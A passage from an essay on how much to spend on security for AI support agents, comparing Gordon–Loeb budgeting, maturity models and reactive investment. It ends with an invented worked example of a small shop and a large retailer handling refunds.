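*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) turns this reasoning into a procedure. A company estimates the value of each set of information and its probability of a breach, puts the results in a grid, and then adds money in steps, each time where it would save the most. In the paper's hypothetical company, some assets with a 60 per cent chance of a breach receive $4 million each, but none with an 80 per cent chance receives that much, because the example assumes that money reduces the highest vulnerabilities faster. The paper acknowledges that there is "no absolute procedure" for determining how productive the spending will be. The division therefore depends on the quality of the company's guesses, and it gives no money to threats that nobody imagined.

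A maturity model offers a ready-made order for building up security practices. OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment builds on OWASP's older Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which rates a company's security practices from 0 to 3 and describes what each level requires. Another forerunner, the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), records which software security activities participating companies carry out, so that other companies can compare themselves.

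Maturity models are good at exposing a component that everyone has forgotten, and they let a manager track progress over several years. But a high maturity level shows only that a company does something regularly and thoroughly, not that doing it prevents attacks. BSIMM records common practice, which may be common for poor reasons.

Average scores are especially misleading. A company that scores 3 for threat modelling, policy, scanning and red teaming but 0 for monitoring with response averages 2.4, while one that scores 2 for all five averages 2.0. The first company has the higher average but might not discover a theft until it notices the financial loss. A minimum score for each component is a safer target than an average.

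The last rule is to move effort after incidents, and economists have made a serious case for it. Böhme and Moore model a defender facing 25 possible threats who doesn't know which is cheapest for the attacker. The attacker exploits the weakest point, and the defender can fix it and wait for the next attack. The table shows some of their results. Return on security investment is the net saving as a percentage of security spending.

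| Defender's uncertainty | Strategy | Defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | All spending in advance | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Moderate | Some spending after attacks | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | All spending in advance | 0 | 100% | None |
| High | Some spending after attacks | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |

A defender with moderate uncertainty who waits suffers more attacks but wastes less money on threats that never arrive. When uncertainty is high, a defender who must buy everything in advance does best to give up, while one who can respond later still has reason to start defending.

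Rubinstein, Sundararajan and colleagues (2009) reach a similar conclusion under worst-case assumptions about the attacker. They show that reactive security can compete with proactive security if the defender learns from past attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest one. The retailer would be overreacting if it spent its whole budget on defending against forged bank notices after the kettle refund.

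Quick responses also help because attacks tend to come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a flaw. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, use a process in which each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. In one simulated example, an attack directly sets off 0.6 others on average. In their results, spending that responds to attacks does significantly better than a fixed plan. However, the defender in their model can improve security continuously and without delay, whereas a retailer may need three months to hire a reviewer.

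These results depend on the defender noticing each attack and surviving it. In Böhme and Moore's example, one attack costs $25,000, a small fraction of the asset's $1 million value. Services Australia couldn't have learnt from its breach during the 83 days before OpenAI's email arrived. Waiting for an incident is also unacceptable when strangers would bear the loss, as they did in the 2026 test breaches. Böhme and Moore say their model leaves out such costs to others.

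Waiting is also less attractive if the defender can reduce uncertainty in advance. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the same model to secure software engineering, treating it as spending that reduces uncertainty about vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs. Threat modelling and red teaming could have similar value for an ML system.

### A small shop and a large retailer

Suppose a shop with six staff uses the same support agent as the large retailer. The shop receives 5,000 emails a month and pays 200 refunds, while the retailer receives 1,000,000 and pays 40,000. All the figures are invented.

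If a person takes one minute to compare each refund with the order and returns records, the shop needs just over three hours a month, or about £67 at £20 an hour. The retailer would need 667 hours, or about £13,300. The shop should have someone approve every refund. The retailer has more reason to build automatic checks and have people review only the refunds that the software flags.

A red team is also harder for the shop to justify. If the shop limits refunds to £200 a day and a theft goes unnoticed for 30 days, it loses £6,000, less than a third of the £20,000 that a red team costs. The retailer, with its limit of £5,000 a day, could lose £150,000 in the same time, so a red team would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of such a loss by more than about 13 percentage points. This comparison covers only refunds, and either company might pay for a few days of testing to protect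 its customers' personal details.

| Rule | Small shop | Large retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Basics first | List every account and tool in a day, require logins, approve refunds by hand | Keep the inventory automatically, scan every night, give each system its own credentials |
| Follow the threat model | Spend a morning with the developer, then fix the routes to money and personal details | Compare the harm that each control prevents per pound, and look again when the agent gains a tool |
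| Follow a maturity model | Use the questions as a checklist and ignore the score | Assess each team yearly and set a minimum for every component |
| Move effort after incidents | Keep a few days' pay for a developer in reserve, and learn from other companies' incidents | Reserve part of the budget and move it when monitoring or testing reveals a pattern |

The first rule should come well before the others for the shop. The shop has too few incidents to learn much from them, and a full maturity assessment could take longer than the repairs. Once it has the basics, a short threat model should be enough to choose the next one or two jobs.

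The Gordon–Loeb model may still help the shop resist a sales pitch for an expensive product. According to the University of Maryland's *Lawrence A. Gordon Directory Page*, the Council of Better Business Bureaus recommended the model to small North American businesses in 2017. If the shop expects to lose £5,000 a year to refund fraud, the model's 37 per cent ceiling is £1,850, so a £10,000 detection product would need unusually good justification.

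The shop shouldn't apply that ceiling to a loss that could put it out of business, because Gordon and Loeb assume a company that cares only about average losses, and they exclude catastrophes. A less severe attack can ruin a small company, because the cost of recovery doesn't shrink in proportion to company size. In the ransomware data that Hastings and Sethumadhavan use, a company with ten times the revenue pays only about a third more to recover, excluding any ransom. The shop could reasonably spend more on tested backups than the formula allows, or give the agent no access to its customers' addresses.

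The large retailer already has most of the basics, so its threat model should guide most new spending. A maturity assessment can show whether the retailer has expanded a popular component, such as red teaming, while its staff still lack the time to read alerts. The retailer also handles enough emails to see patterns in its incidents. If it reserves a tenth of its annual budget, it can respond to a new kind of attack without cancelling planned work.
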